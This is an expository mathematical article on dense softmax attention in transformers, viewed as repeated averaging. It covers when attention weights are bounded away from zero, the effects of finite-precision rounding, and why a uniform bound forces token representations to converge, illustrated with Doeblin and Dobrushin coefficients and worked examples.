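# Dense softmax attention as averaging: when every weight stays positive, and whether token representations then collapse

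## What does a softmax attention layer do to its tokens?

A transformer is a neural network that treats its input as a collection of tokens, which are word pieces in a language model, image patches in an image model, and nodes in a graph model. Each token has a vector of numbers, called its representation, which is updated by a stack of layers in turn. Most of the computation in a layer is done on each token separately, and attention is the only step where tokens exchange information.

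*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer and its standard form of attention. For each token, the softmax function produces nonnegative weights over the tokens that sum to one, and the layer uses these weights to compute a weighted average of vectors. Attention is dense when every token gives positive weight to every other token.

Averaging vectors makes them more alike, so a network that averages at every layer might end with the same vector at every token and lose whatever distinguished one word or patch from another. This does happen in the simplest mathematical model, under precise conditions. Trained networks contain other parts, so the result may not apply directly to them.

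### From scores to weights

Write N for the number of tokens and x_i for the vector of token i. Two learned matrices turn each vector into a query, q_i = W_Q x_i, and a key, k_i = W_K x_i. The query belongs to the token that receives information and the key to the token that supplies it. The dot product q_i · k_j is the raw score of the pair, and dividing it by a positive number τ, the temperature, gives the score s_ij. Softmax exponentiates the scores in each row and rescales them to sum to one:

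A_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_i1) + exp(s_i2) + … + exp(s_iN)).

The entry A_ij is the weight token i gives to token j. Raising the temperature τ makes these weights more even, and lowering it concentrates them on the tokens with the highest scores. Vaswani and colleagues set τ to √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in a query. Their base model has d_k = 64, so τ = 8. They wanted to keep scores from growing with dimension, because the dot product of a query and a key has variance d_k if their entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. They suspected that large scores push softmax into regions where its gradients almost vanish, which slows learning.

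The attention weights depend only on the differences between scores in the same row. Adding 5 to every score in a row multiplies the numerator and denominator of each weight by the same factor, so the weights don't change. *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (Lee, 2026) uses this property to subtract each row's mean score without affecting the weights.

The N weights of each token form one row of the attention matrix A. Such a matrix, with nonnegative entries and rows that each sum to one, is row-stochastic. Stack the token vectors as the rows of a matrix X, and the averaging step becomes

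X ← AX.

A real transformer layer also multiplies the vectors by a learned value matrix, adds the layer's input back to its output (the residual connection), rescales each vector (normalization) and passes it through a small feed-forward network. The pure averaging model keeps only the mixing of tokens. Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, and Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, both stress that this mixing is the only part of the layer that a row-stochastic matrix describes.

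### Three tokens by hand

Suppose three tokens have the feature vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the query and key matrices are both the identity. The raw score of a pair is then the dot product of its vectors. A temperature of τ = 1/ln 2, about 1.44, keeps the arithmetic simple, because dividing a raw score r by τ and exponentiating gives 2 to the power r.

| Token | Old vector | Raw scores with tokens 1, 2, 3 | Powers of two | Weights | New vector |
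|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 1 | 2, 1, 2 | 2/5, 1/5, 2/5 | (4/5, 3/5) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 2 | 1/5, 2/5, 2/5 | (3/5, 4/5) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 1, 1, 2 | 2, 2, 4 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | (3/4, 3/4) |

The new vector of token 1, for instance, is 2/5 · (1, 0) + 1/5 · (0, 1) + 2/5 · (1, 1) = (4/5, 3/5).

In the first coordinate, the tokens' values were 1, 0 and 1, and they are now 0.8, 0.6 and 0.75. The gap between the largest and smallest values, called the diameter of that coordinate, has shrunk from 1 to 0.2. The diameter is the main measure of how different the tokens still are.

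The second layer computes new weights from the new vectors. The raw scores now all lie between 0.96 and 1.125, so every weight is close to one third, between 0.323 and 0.345. The tokens move to about (0.7181, 0.7163), (0.7163, 0.7181) and (0.7172, 0.7172), and the diameter drops to 0.0018. The first layer shrank the diameter fivefold and the second more than a hundredfold, because similar tokens have nearly equal scores and so mix more evenly.

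The tokens meet at a weighted mean of their starting vectors rather than at the plain mean, (2/3, 2/3). Multiplying the two attention matrices shows that token 3 contributes about 43% of the result and each of the others about 28%. Token 3 has the longest vector, so its dot products are larger and it receives more weight.

Halving the temperature τ in the same example turns the powers of two into powers of four. Token 1 now has weights 4/9, 1/9 and 4/9, and the diameter after one layer is 1/3 instead of 1/5. As τ grows without limit, every weight tends to 1/3, and all three tokens approach the plain mean in a single layer.

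### Why the tokens cannot spread out

A weighted average with nonnegative weights that sum to one is a convex combination. The set of all convex combinations of some vectors is their convex hull. For points on a sheet of paper, the hull is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. In the example, the hull is the triangle with corners (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and all three new vectors lie inside it.

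A lemma in *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) shows that, for every attention matrix, the output of a single attention head (one copy of the attention mechanism) lies in the convex hull of the vectors it averages. It also shows that a head can produce every point of the hull if suitable queries can generate any pattern of scores, although finite scores can only approach the hull's boundary because they never make a weight exactly zero. *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage* (2020) conjectures that confinement to the hull makes the network harder to adjust during training. Its experiments give this some support, since removing the constraint made results less sensitive to training settings.

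Let m be the smallest and M the largest value of some coordinate across the tokens. Each new value is an average of numbers between m and M, so it also lies between m and M, and the new diameter in that coordinate is at most M − m. For the same reason, no new vector is longer than the longest old one. Each layer averages the vectors from the layer before, so its convex hull lies inside the previous hull. Tokens in the pure averaging model therefore stay bounded, however many layers there are.

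None of this guarantees that the diameter shrinks. If A is the identity matrix, every token gives all its weight to itself and no token moves. Whether the tokens move closer together depends on which weights are nonzero and how large they are.

### The support as a graph

The support of an attention matrix is the set of token pairs with a nonzero weight, and it can be drawn as a directed graph. *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues, 2024) draws an arrow from token j to token i whenever token i attends to token j, so the arrows follow the flow of information. A token that attends to itself has an arrow to itself.

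A path of several edges in the graph represents attention across several layers. Suppose token 2 gives weight to token 1 in the first layer, and token 3 gives weight to token 2 in the second. Then some of token 1's original vector reaches token 3 after two layers, even if token 3 never gives weight to token 1 directly. The product of the two attention matrices has a nonzero entry for tokens 1 and 3.

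Attention has full support when all N² arrows are present, as all nine are in the three-token example. Any softmax over finite scores has full support, because an exponential is never zero. Missing arrows come from a deliberate change to the mechanism. For example, Vaswani and colleagues set the scores for later positions to minus infinity in the part of their network that generates text, so that tokens could not read those positions.

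### Consensus and rank collapse

Consensus is the state in which all tokens have the same vector c. Every coordinate then has diameter zero, and all N rows of X equal c. X therefore has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single nonzero vector, or rank zero if c is the zero vector.

The converse is false, because tokens can form a matrix of rank one without being identical. Tokens at (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) do so because they all point in the same direction, yet they are three different vectors. Tokens split between v and −v also form a matrix of rank one. Altafini (2026), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Discrete-Time Self-Attention Dynamics in Transformers*, calls that arrangement bipartite consensus.

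Rank one implies more for the attention matrix A than for the token matrix. *Aggregation Dispersion* (2026) includes a short proof that a row-stochastic matrix has rank one exactly when all its rows are equal. Proportional rows that each sum to one must be identical. If A has rank one, every token receives the same average, so one layer produces consensus whatever the tokens were.

Papers use the terms for this collapse inconsistently. "Over-smoothing" comes from work on graph neural networks, where node vectors grow similar as layers accumulate, and "token uniformity" comes from work on transformers. Wu and colleagues and Altafini both list these as other names for rank collapse. Roth (2024), in *Simplifying the Theory on Over-Smoothing*, distinguishes over-smoothing from rank collapse. Roth first divides X by its overall size, then defines rank collapse as the rescaled matrix approaching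 rank-one matrices of any kind. Over-smoothing is the special case in which these matrices have a fixed form. For plain averaging, that form has identical rows. *Towards Understanding and Avoiding Limitations of Convolutions on Graphs* (2026) adds that the distinction matters in practice because a measure designed for over-smoothing will miss many cases of rank collapse.

Rescaling can change whether tokens count as approaching consensus. For example, if two tokens start at v and −v and each gives weight 0.6 to itself and 0.4 to the other, one layer moves them to 0.2v and −0.2v, and the next to 0.04v and −0.04v. Their difference goes to zero, so by the diameter they approach consensus at the origin. But if we divide by the overall size after each layer, they remain as opposed as at the start, which is rank collapse in Roth's sense without over-smoothing. The diameter is the more natural measure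 for the pure averaging model, because that model has no step that would enlarge small differences again.

### Repeated averaging before transformers

Andrey Markov introduced row-stochastic matrices at the start of the twentieth century to describe random movement. In such a matrix, A_ij is the probability that a walker at position i jumps to position j. The new value of a feature at token i is the average value that a walker starting at i finds after one jump. Over several layers, the walker moves from the last layer to the first. Consensus for every choice of starting vectors means that the walker's final position no longer depends on where the walk began.

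A closer analogy is the group described by the statistician Morris DeGroot in 1974, whose members repeatedly replace their opinions with weighted averages of everyone's opinions. Wolitzky (2022), in *The DeGroot Learning Model*, works through an example with three people. Person 1 weighs all three opinions equally. Person 2 gives half the weight to person 1's opinion and half to their own. Person 3 gives a quarter to person 2's opinion and three quarters to their own. Starting from 1, 0 and 0, their opinions move to 1/3, 1/2 and 0, then to 5/18, 5/12 and 1/8, and in the long run all converge to 3/11. Two of the nine weights are zero, so consensus does not require every weight to be positive.

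Convergence still requires some condition on the links. In another of Wolitzky's examples, person 1 averages persons 2 and 3, and both of them copy person 1. Opinions 1, 0, 0 become 0, 1, 1, then return to 1, 0, 0, and the cycle repeats forever, so the diameter stays at 1. The theorem for DeGroot's model rules this out by requiring that everyone can reach everyone else along the links and that the lengths of the closed loops have no common divisor larger than one. Full support meets both requirements, since every person links directly to everyone, including themselves.

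DeGroot's group uses the same weights at every step, but attention computes new weights from the current tokens at each layer. A stack of L layers therefore applies a product of L different matrices, A⁽ᴸ⁾ ⋯ A⁽²⁾A⁽¹⁾. A theorem about powers of one fixed matrix is not enough to determine whether the tokens collapse.

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) brought the question to transformers in *Attention is not all you need*. They studied stacks of attention layers without residual connections or feed-forward networks and proved that, for weight matrices and inputs within certain bounds, the output approaches a rank-one matrix far faster than exponentially. They tracked the distance from X to the nearest matrix with identical rows, rather than rank itself. This distance is zero exactly at consensus. In their experiments, the convergence also appeared well outside the range the theorem covers.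 According to *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026), many other empirical studies have observed tokens moving closer together as transformers get deeper.

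## When is every attention weight bounded away from zero?

Softmax over finite scores is always positive, so dense attention gives every token a positive weight at every layer. This alone does not make token representations converge, because the weights can shrink toward zero from one layer to the next. The convergence argument needs a uniform lower bound, meaning a single constant ε > 0 such that every weight, in every row and at every layer, is at least ε.

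### Positive weights without a common bound

In a two-token example, each token gives weight w_t to the other and 1 − w_t to itself at layer t. If their values in some coordinate are a and b before the layer, their difference after it is (1 − 2w_t)(a − b), so each layer multiplies the diameter by |1 − 2w_t|.

Now let w_t = 1/(2(t + 1)²), which gives the weights 1/8, 1/18, 1/32 and so on. These weights are all positive, but they get arbitrarily close to zero. Successive layers multiply the diameter by 3/4, 8/9, 15/16, …, and the product of the first L factors is (L + 2)/(2L + 2), which tends to 1/2. Tokens that start one unit apart therefore stay more than half a unit apart, even though they attend to each other at every layer.

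The score differences needed to produce these weights seem modest. A token's score with itself must exceed its score with the other token by 1.9 at layer 1, 5.5 at layer 10 and 9.9 at layer 100. A temperature that falls towards zero roughly in proportion to 1/ln t is enough to produce these differences.

A uniform bound is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. With w_t = 1/(2(t + 1)), the weights also fall to zero, but the factors 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, … multiply to 1/(L + 1), so the tokens still converge. These weights have an infinite sum, while those of the first example add up to about 0.32. Wu and colleagues quote a general criterion of this kind from the theory of matrix products. It uses the ratio of the smallest entry to the largest in each layer's matrix. If these ratios have an infinite sum over the layers, the rows of the product become proportional, which makes them equal when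 the matrices are row-stochastic. Under a uniform bound, each layer adds at least ε to the sum, so the criterion is met.

For a network with a fixed number of layers and a single input, the smallest of its finitely many attention weights is such an ε. The uniform bound is an additional assumption when the depth is unlimited or the same ε must hold for every input.

### From bounded vectors to bounded weights

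Suppose that the query and key matrices are the identity, as in the three-token example, and that no token vector is longer than B. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the absolute value of a dot product is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths, so |x_i · x_j| ≤ B². Each score is a dot product divided by the temperature τ, so it lies between −B²/τ and B²/τ.

The weight A_ij is a fraction. Its numerator, exp(s_ij), is at least exp(−B²/τ). Its denominator is a sum of N exponentials, none larger than exp(B²/τ), so it is at most N exp(B²/τ). Dividing gives

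A_ij ≥ exp(−2B²/τ) / N.

Swapping the roles of the largest and smallest exponentials gives an upper bound, A_ij ≤ exp(2B²/τ)/N. Only differences between scores matter here. If the scores in every row differ by at most Δ, then

e^(−Δ)/N ≤ A_ij ≤ e^Δ/N,

and the bound on vector lengths supplies Δ = 2B²/τ.

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) and Horbatko's *Sessa* (2026) have quite different aims, but both use versions of this estimate to study how attention spreads out over long inputs. *Sessa* proposes a network that places attention inside a feedback loop. Horbatko takes N to be the number of tokens visible to a given position, so the estimate also covers models that hide later tokens.

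### The sharp bound

The derivation above is slightly wasteful. It lets token j have the lowest possible score in the numerator and the highest possible score in the denominator, although both are the same number. Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(s_ij) removes the inconsistency:

A_ij = 1 / (1 + Σ_{l≠j} exp(s_il − s_ij)) ≥ 1 / (1 + (N − 1)e^Δ).

No larger constant works for all vectors of length at most B. Let u be a unit vector, with N − 1 tokens at Bu and one at −Bu. Each token at Bu has score B²/τ with every token at Bu, including itself, and −B²/τ with the token at −Bu. It therefore gives the token at −Bu a weight of exactly 1/(1 + (N − 1)e^Δ).

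The same arrangement also produces the largest possible weight. The odd token's weight on itself is e^Δ/(e^Δ + N − 1), which is always below 1. The simpler upper bound e^Δ/N is uninformative when Δ exceeds ln N, because it is then above 1. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) works out softmax weights for rows whose scores take two values. The sharp lower bound occurs when one score is low and the rest are high, and the sharp upper bound when one is high and the rest are low.

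For four tokens (N = 4) with vectors no longer than B = 1, the bounds are:

| Temperature τ | Score spread Δ | Simple lower bound | Sharp lower bound | Sharp upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.205 | 0.214 | 0.289 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.034 | 0.043 | 0.711 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.0046 | 0.0061 | 0.948 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁹ |

The simple lower bound is at least (N − 1)/N of the sharp one, so with a thousand tokens it is at most 0.1% smaller. Temperature matters far more than the choice of bound, since lowering τ from 1 to 0.1 divides either bound by more than 60 million.

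Calculating Δ from vector lengths can also make it much larger than the actual difference between scores. In the three-token example, the longest vector has length √2 and τ = 1/ln 2, so Δ = 4 ln 2 and e^Δ = 16. The sharp bound is then 1/33, or about 0.03, but the smallest weight in the first layer was 1/5. The scores within each row differed by only ln 2, and using that value as Δ gives 1/(1 + 2 · 2) = 1/5, which matches the smallest weight exactly.

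### Learned queries and keys

With learned matrices, the score is s_ij = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j)/τ. The operator norm of a matrix, written ‖W‖, is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. Queries are then no longer than ‖W_Q‖B and keys no longer than ‖W_K‖B, and both weight bounds hold with

Δ = 2‖W_Q‖‖W_K‖B²/τ.

*Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (2025) combines the two matrices into one with norm at most Γ and, without a separate temperature, derives a spread of about 2ΓB² for full attention. A mask that hides some pairs of tokens can reduce the spread, because the largest and smallest scores are then taken over fewer pairs.

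Using the distances between keys gives a finer estimate. Two scores in row i differ by q_i · (k_j − k_l)/τ, so keys with large norms need not make any weight small if they lie close together. This happened in the second layer of the three-token example.

The way a model encodes token order can also affect the bound. Rotary encodings rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. Rotation does not change a vector's length, so the bound still holds, as *Causal Optimal-Transport Attention* (Lian, 2026) and *Why Do Accumulated Transformations Extrapolate?* (2026) both point out. Other encodings add a number to each score. If that number never exceeds b in absolute value, it adds at most 2b to Δ.

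ALiBi (attention with linear biases) subtracts a multiple of the distance between two tokens from their attention score. Lian notes that this rules out a positive lower bound that holds for all input lengths. A bound still exists for a fixed input length N, but it can be extremely small. The language model BLOOM uses ALiBi, with a multiple of about 0.707 per token in its steepest heads. Over 2,048 tokens the subtraction reaches 1,447, and e^(−1447) is about 10⁻⁶²⁹.

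### Why the bound lasts from layer to layer

The derivation uses a bound B on the length of the token vectors at a given layer. In the pure averaging model, the same B works for every layer: the length of the longest starting vector, because tokens never leave the convex hull of their starting vectors. The same ε then applies at every layer if τ is fixed or, with learned matrices, if ‖W_Q‖‖W_K‖/τ stays below one constant across layers.

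Hou and Tang (2026), in *Mitigating Global Feature Collapse in Graph ODEs via Hysteretic Topology Evolution*, prove this for a model with continuous depth. Their tokens follow the differential equation

dx_i/dt = Σ_j A_ij x_j − x_i,

in which time plays the role of depth and each token drifts towards its current weighted average. Their Lemma A.10 shows that every token remains a convex combination of the starting vectors at all times, even though the weights change as the tokens move. Corollary A.11 applies this to dense softmax attention. The equation has a solution for at least a short time. The convex hull keeps that solution from growing, so it continues for all time. Cauchy–Schwarz then gives A_ij ≥ exp(−2B²/τ)/N throughout, and from this Hou and Tang deduce that the tokens converge to one vector.

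The hull argument is simpler for discrete layers. The update x_i ← (1 − h)x_i + h Σ_j A_ij x_j, with h between 0 and 1, moves each token a fraction h of the way to its average, so the result is again a convex combination of the tokens. The case h = 1 is the pure averaging model. For smaller h, the weight a token gives to any other token is multiplied by h, so the lower bound becomes hε.

For discrete layers with value matrices, Wu and colleagues conclude that the same positive lower bound ε holds in every layer, though they don't compute it. They assume that the operator norms of all query and key matrices stay below one constant C, and that the product of the value matrices stays bounded with depth. If each layer rescales its tokens to length 1, the assumption on value matrices is unnecessary. For full attention, the derivation above then gives the explicit lower bound exp(−2C²/τ)/N. Without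 such rescaling, value matrices and residual connections can make features grow with depth, so there may be no single B that holds for every layer.

*Softmax is not Enough* argues that scores are bounded in every attention layer of a language model, because the model draws its input from a finite vocabulary. This is convincing for a network of fixed depth, since a finite vocabulary gives finitely many starting vectors and an ordinary layer turns bounded inputs into bounded outputs. But the bound may get worse with each layer, so the argument does not give a single ε that holds for networks of every depth.

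### What keeps scores bounded in trained models

Many transformers normalize each token's vector just before attention. Lian observes that this bounds the vector's norm regardless of text length, so the queries, keys and dot-product scores are bounded too.

The resulting constant can still be too small to be useful. Suppose a model normalizes vectors with 4,096 entries so that the root mean square of the entries is 1, which gives each vector length 64. If the query and key matrices have operator norm 1 and each query has 128 entries, then τ = √128 and Δ is about 724, so the guaranteed minimum weight is below 10⁻³¹⁴.

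Query–key normalization acts closer to the softmax. It rescales every query and key to length 1, so their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them. It then multiplies this cosine by a factor λ. All scores therefore lie between −λ and λ, which gives Δ = 2λ. With λ = 10 the spread is 20, as in the last row of the table above. If the model learns λ during training, the guarantee depends on how tightly λ is limited. *Why Do Accumulated Transformations Extrapolate?* uses scores of this cosine form. For an ordinary attention head, it must assume limits on the lengths of queries and keys, and it states that its result does not cover all trained transformers.

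Soft-capping replaces each score s by z · tanh(s/z), which always lies between −z and z. Small scores hardly change, while large ones level off near z or −z. *When Attention Goes Blind* (Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's language model Gemma 2 uses z = 50. With that cap, a score of 10 becomes 9.9 and a score of 100 becomes 48.2. Clipping instead sets any score above c to c and any score below −c to −c, which gives Δ = 2c.

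Gemma 2 caps attention logits at 50, which allows a spread Δ of nearly 100. The simple bound then guarantees only that every weight is at least e^(−100), or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, times the uniform value 1/N. The cap therefore keeps every weight bounded away from zero, but attention can still be extremely concentrated. For the same bound to guarantee at least a tenth of the uniform value, Δ must be at most ln 10, which means a cap of about 1.15.

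Schröder and colleagues also tested this cap in small, 148-million-parameter language models that used ALiBi. They capped the dot-product part of the attention score but not the distance penalty, so the total attention score still had no bound independent of length. On a task that required finding one fact in a long document, capping alone lowered the task score within the training length from 0.65 to 0.58. They recommend restricting the range of attention scores, but not with this cap as it stands.

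### Weights that round to zero

Every bound so far assumes exact arithmetic. On a computer, a positive exponential too small to store becomes exactly zero. Standard softmax code first subtracts the largest score in the row, so the largest exponential is 1 and the others depend on how far their scores fall below the maximum.

Schröder and colleagues measured when this happens in the software library PyTorch, for the 32-bit format fp32 and the 16-bit format bf16. *P-Cast Precision in FP8 Attention* (Lau, 2026) derives the corresponding limits for FP8, an 8-bit format in which some fast attention programs store the exponentials before using them to average the vectors. The last column of the table gives the temperature for each limit, calculated from Δ = 2B²/τ.

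| Number format | Distance below the maximum score at which the exponential becomes zero | Temperature that rules this out when B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 103.3 | above 0.0194 |
| bf16 | 92.2 | above 0.0217 |
| FP8 | 6.9 | above 0.289 |
| FP8, after multiplying by 256 | 12.5 | above 0.161 |

Gemma 2's cap falls between the first two limits. The value e^(−100) is nonzero in fp32 but becomes zero in bf16. Even in fp32, dividing it by a row sum above about 50 produces zero.

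In fp32 arithmetic, weights that stay positive are also uniformly bounded away from zero. The smallest positive fp32 number is 2⁻¹⁴⁹, about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so if no stored weight in a stack of layers is zero, they are all at least this large. The remaining question is whether any weights are stored as zero.

Some attention weights do round to zero in trained models with ALiBi. In BLOOM's heads with the steepest distance penalty, the penalty alone passes the bf16 limit at 131 tokens. For a layer with 16 heads and the usual ALiBi settings, Schröder and colleagues calculated that 35.6% of the weights for a token at position 2,048 round to zero, averaged over heads, if all dot products are zero. The fractions they measured in trained BLOOM, Falcon-RW and MPT models were close to this prediction. The zeros did little harm in their own small models, where limiting the penalty to −87, which stops it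 from producing zeros alone, left performance on retrieval tasks and standard benchmarks essentially unchanged.

In FP8, ordinary differences between a score and the maximum can be large enough to make the weight zero. The risk is greatest with an attention sink, a token that receives a disproportionate share of attention from many others. Lau simulated rows of 4,096 tokens in which four sinks scored well above the rest. With the sinks 7 points above the mean of the others, 82% of the other tokens' weights became zero, although those tokens together held about half of the total attention. Multiplying the exponentials by 256 before storing them removed all the zeros at that setting, but with the sinks 12 points ahead, 68% of the weights still became zero. Lau cites typical leads of 6 to 13 points in trained language models, but the zero fractions come from simulated scores.

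The order of computation can also change the support, even between programs that implement the same attention formula. Fast attention programs process a row in blocks and compare each score with the largest one found so far. If the sinks come first, all later scores are compared with a high maximum. FlashAttention-3, a widely used program of this type, processes the row from the end and also multiplies by 256. In Lau's model, this combination makes zeros practically impossible for up to a million tokens.

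FP8 rounding can also break the row-stochastic property. In ordinary softmax code, a zeroed exponential is also missing from the row sum, so the remaining weights grow slightly and still sum to one. The FP8 programs that Lau analyses compute the row sum before rounding. If rounding then turns some exponentials into zeros, the remaining weights are not rescaled to make up for the loss, so the output can shrink towards the origin and leave the convex hull.

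Some theoretical work relies on rounding to make attention weights exactly zero. In *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, Zhou and Lu (2026) design a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The design requires attention to select exactly one token, so they set the winning score 256 above all others. In 32-bit arithmetic, this gives the winner weight 1 and every other token weight 0. They exclude soft-capping because a cap of 50, for example, would make a gap of 256 impossible, and they state that the result does not extend to softmax in exact arithmetic. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) also assumes limited precision. Its softmax divides all weight equally among the top-scoring tokens once the input exceeds a length that depends on the precision and the model.

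Rounding can change the long-run outcome of the pure averaging model. If half of the tokens start at u and half at −u, with B = 1 and τ = 0.01, the score spread is 200. In exact arithmetic, each token then gives the opposite group a total weight of about 10⁻⁸⁷. That weight grows as the gap narrows, and the two groups come together after roughly 10⁸⁴ layers. In fp32, the weights between the groups round to exactly zero, so the groups never move.

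Even weights far above the smallest number fp32 can store may have no effect, because an fp32 number carries only 24 significant binary digits. Adding a contribution smaller than about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of a running total leaves the total unchanged. If τ is 0.1 instead, the spread is 20 and the opposite group has a combined weight of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so the averages again come out as u and −u.

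## Why does a positive lower bound make all tokens converge?

The convergence argument has three premises:

1. At every layer, each token's new vector is a weighted average of the current token vectors.
2. Every weight is at least ε, with the same positive ε at every layer.
3. The number of layers is unlimited.

Under these premises, all tokens approach one common vector, a state called consensus. The pure averaging model satisfies premise 1 by definition, and premise 2 holds with ε = e^(−Δ)/N when the vectors are bounded and the temperature is fixed. Premise 3 is an idealization, but the proof also bounds how much the tokens can differ after any finite number of layers.

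The weights may change from layer to layer and depend on the tokens, as attention weights do, because the proof only needs the premises to hold for the matrices that occur as one input passes through the layers. It therefore shows only that tokens within the same input converge to a common vector. Two different inputs will usually end at different vectors.

### Splitting off a uniform average

Let z = (z_1, …, z_N) be the tokens' values in one feature coordinate. One layer turns z into Az. The diameter of z, written diam(z), is its largest entry minus its smallest.

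Every entry of A is at least ε, so we can subtract ε from each entry and still have a nonnegative matrix. Its rows now sum to 1 − Nε. Dividing by 1 − Nε makes it row-stochastic again; call the result M. Let U be the matrix whose entries all equal 1/N. Then

A = Nε · U + (1 − Nε) · M.

The layer is now a mixture of two averaging steps. U gives every token the plain mean of z. That is the same number for all tokens, so it has no effect on the differences between them. M is an ordinary averaging step, so its outputs lie between the smallest and largest entries of z. It follows that

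diam(Az) = (1 − Nε) · diam(Mz) ≤ (1 − Nε) · diam(z).

(N weights of at least ε sum to one, so Nε cannot exceed 1. If it equals 1, then A = U and the tokens agree after a single layer.)

The same inequality holds at every layer, so after L layers the diameter is at most (1 − Nε)^L times its starting value. This bound tends to zero as L grows. For softmax attention, Nε is at least e^(−Δ), so each layer multiplies the diameter by at most 1 − e^(−Δ).

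In the first layer of the three-token example, the smallest weight is 1/5, so Nε = 3/5 and the diameter must shrink to at most 2/5 of its original size. It actually shrank to 1/5. The bound is loose because it uses 1/5 as the minimum for every column, although every token's weight on token 3 is at least 2/5.

Wolfgang Doeblin's coefficient, from a 1937 report, corrects for this. It is the sum of each column's smallest entry. Chestnut and Lladser (2010), in *Occupancy distributions in Markov chains via Doeblin's ergodicity coefficient*, prove that this sum, α, is the largest share of A that can be split off as a matrix with identical rows. In the example, the column minima are 1/5, 1/5 and 2/5, so α = 4/5 and the guaranteed factor 1 − α is 1/5, which equals the actual factor.

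They also describe the split as a coin toss, which fits the picture of a random walker moving from the last layer back to the first. At each step, the walker picks its next token from the common row with probability α (heads), wherever it is, and otherwise moves according to M (tails). Chestnut and Lladser call a head a "memory-breaker" because the walker's position afterwards does not depend on where it began. Under premise 2 the chance of heads is at least Nε at each layer, so the chance of L tails in a row is at most (1 − Nε)^L, the same factor that bounds the diameter.

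### The Dobrushin coefficient

Doeblin's coefficient counts only the weight that all N rows have in common. The diameter, however, is a difference between two tokens, so it is enough to compare rows two at a time. The overlap of rows i and k is the sum over j of the smaller of A_ij and A_kj. The Dobrushin coefficient is one minus the smallest overlap:

κ(A) = 1 − min over i, k of Σ_j min(A_ij, A_kj) = ½ · max over i, k of Σ_j |A_ij − A_kj|.

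The two forms agree because |a − b| = a + b − 2 min(a, b), and each row sums to one. The coefficient is 0 when all rows are identical and 1 when at least two tokens attend to no token in common.

Biccari and colleagues give a short proof that one layer multiplies the diameter by at most κ. Suppose rows i and k have overlap o. The shared weights contribute the same amount to both new values and cancel from their difference. Each row has weight 1 − o left over, which it spends on values between the smallest and largest entries of z. The two new values therefore differ by at most (1 − o) · diam(z), and 1 − o is never more than κ. If every weight is at least ε, any two rows overlap by at least Nε, so

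κ(A) ≤ 1 − Nε ≤ 1 − e^(−Δ).

No smaller factor than κ works for every z. If rows i and k are the two with the least overlap, and z_j is 1 wherever row i has more weight than row k and 0 elsewhere, then their new values differ by exactly κ. Gaubert and Qu (2013), in *Dobrushin's ergodicity coefficient for Markov operators on cones*, describe the coefficient as the one-step contraction rate of the diameter. In the three-token example, rows 1 and 2 overlap least, which gives κ = 1/5. The first-coordinate values 1, 0, 1 are such a worst case, and their diameter went from 1 to 0.2.

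The coefficient κ can also be interpreted using random walkers. If two walkers start at tokens i and k, their jumps can be coordinated so that they land on the same token with probability equal to the overlap of rows i and k. The smallest such probability over all pairs is 1 − κ. Doeblin's coefficient is the corresponding probability that N walkers, one starting at each token, all land on the same token. *Doeblin Coefficients and Related Measures* (2023) develops this interpretation.

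Roland Dobrushin published the coefficient in 1956, in work on random processes whose transition matrix changes with time. Seneta (2006), in *Markov and the Creation of Markov Chains*, finds it explicitly in Markov's first paper on chains, from 1906. Markov wanted to show that the law of large numbers can hold for dependent variables, because he believed his rival Pavel Nekrasov had claimed that it required independence. Markov worked mainly with positive matrices, the equivalent of full support, and left the coefficient out of his later papers.

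One step of the walk also multiplies the distance between two distributions of the walker's position by at most the same coefficient κ, where distance is half the sum of absolute differences. De Pasquale, Smith and colleagues (2022) explain this by duality in *Dual Seminorms, Ergodic Coefficients and Semicontraction Theory*. Averaging applies A to a column of values, the walk applies the transpose of A to a distribution, and the two measures of distance are matched so that both operations have the same worst-case contraction factor.

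### Why eigenvalues are not enough

If every layer used the same matrix A, its eigenvalues would determine the long-run rate of convergence. An eigenvalue is a number λ for which some nonzero vector z satisfies Az = λz. A row-stochastic matrix always has the eigenvalue 1, because averaging leaves equal values unchanged. The eigenvalue with the next-largest absolute value, λ₂, determines how fast the remaining differences shrink when A is applied repeatedly. Its absolute value is never larger than κ and can be much smaller, so it often gives a better long-run estimate for a fixed matrix.

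For a sequence of different matrices, λ₂ can be badly misleading. Consider two ways of updating three tokens:

- **P:** token 1 keeps its value, token 2 copies token 1, and token 3 copies token 2.
- **Q:** token 1 copies token 2, token 2 copies token 3, and token 3 keeps its value.

Applying P twice gives every token the value of token 1, and applying Q twice gives every token the value of token 3. Both matrices therefore have λ₂ = 0. But if P and Q alternate, the values 1, 0, 0 become 1, 1, 0 under P and return to 1, 0, 0 under Q, so the tokens never agree.

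These matrices contain zeros, but the problem remains when every weight is positive. If we replace each matrix with 97% of itself plus 3% of the uniform average U, every weight is at least 0.01. The uniform part adds the same number to every token, so λ₂ is still 0, and either matrix on its own reaches consensus in two layers. When the two alternate from the same starting values, each layer multiplies the diameter by exactly 0.97, leaving 4.8% of it after 100 layers. The Dobrushin coefficient κ is 0.97 for both matrices, which matches this rate.

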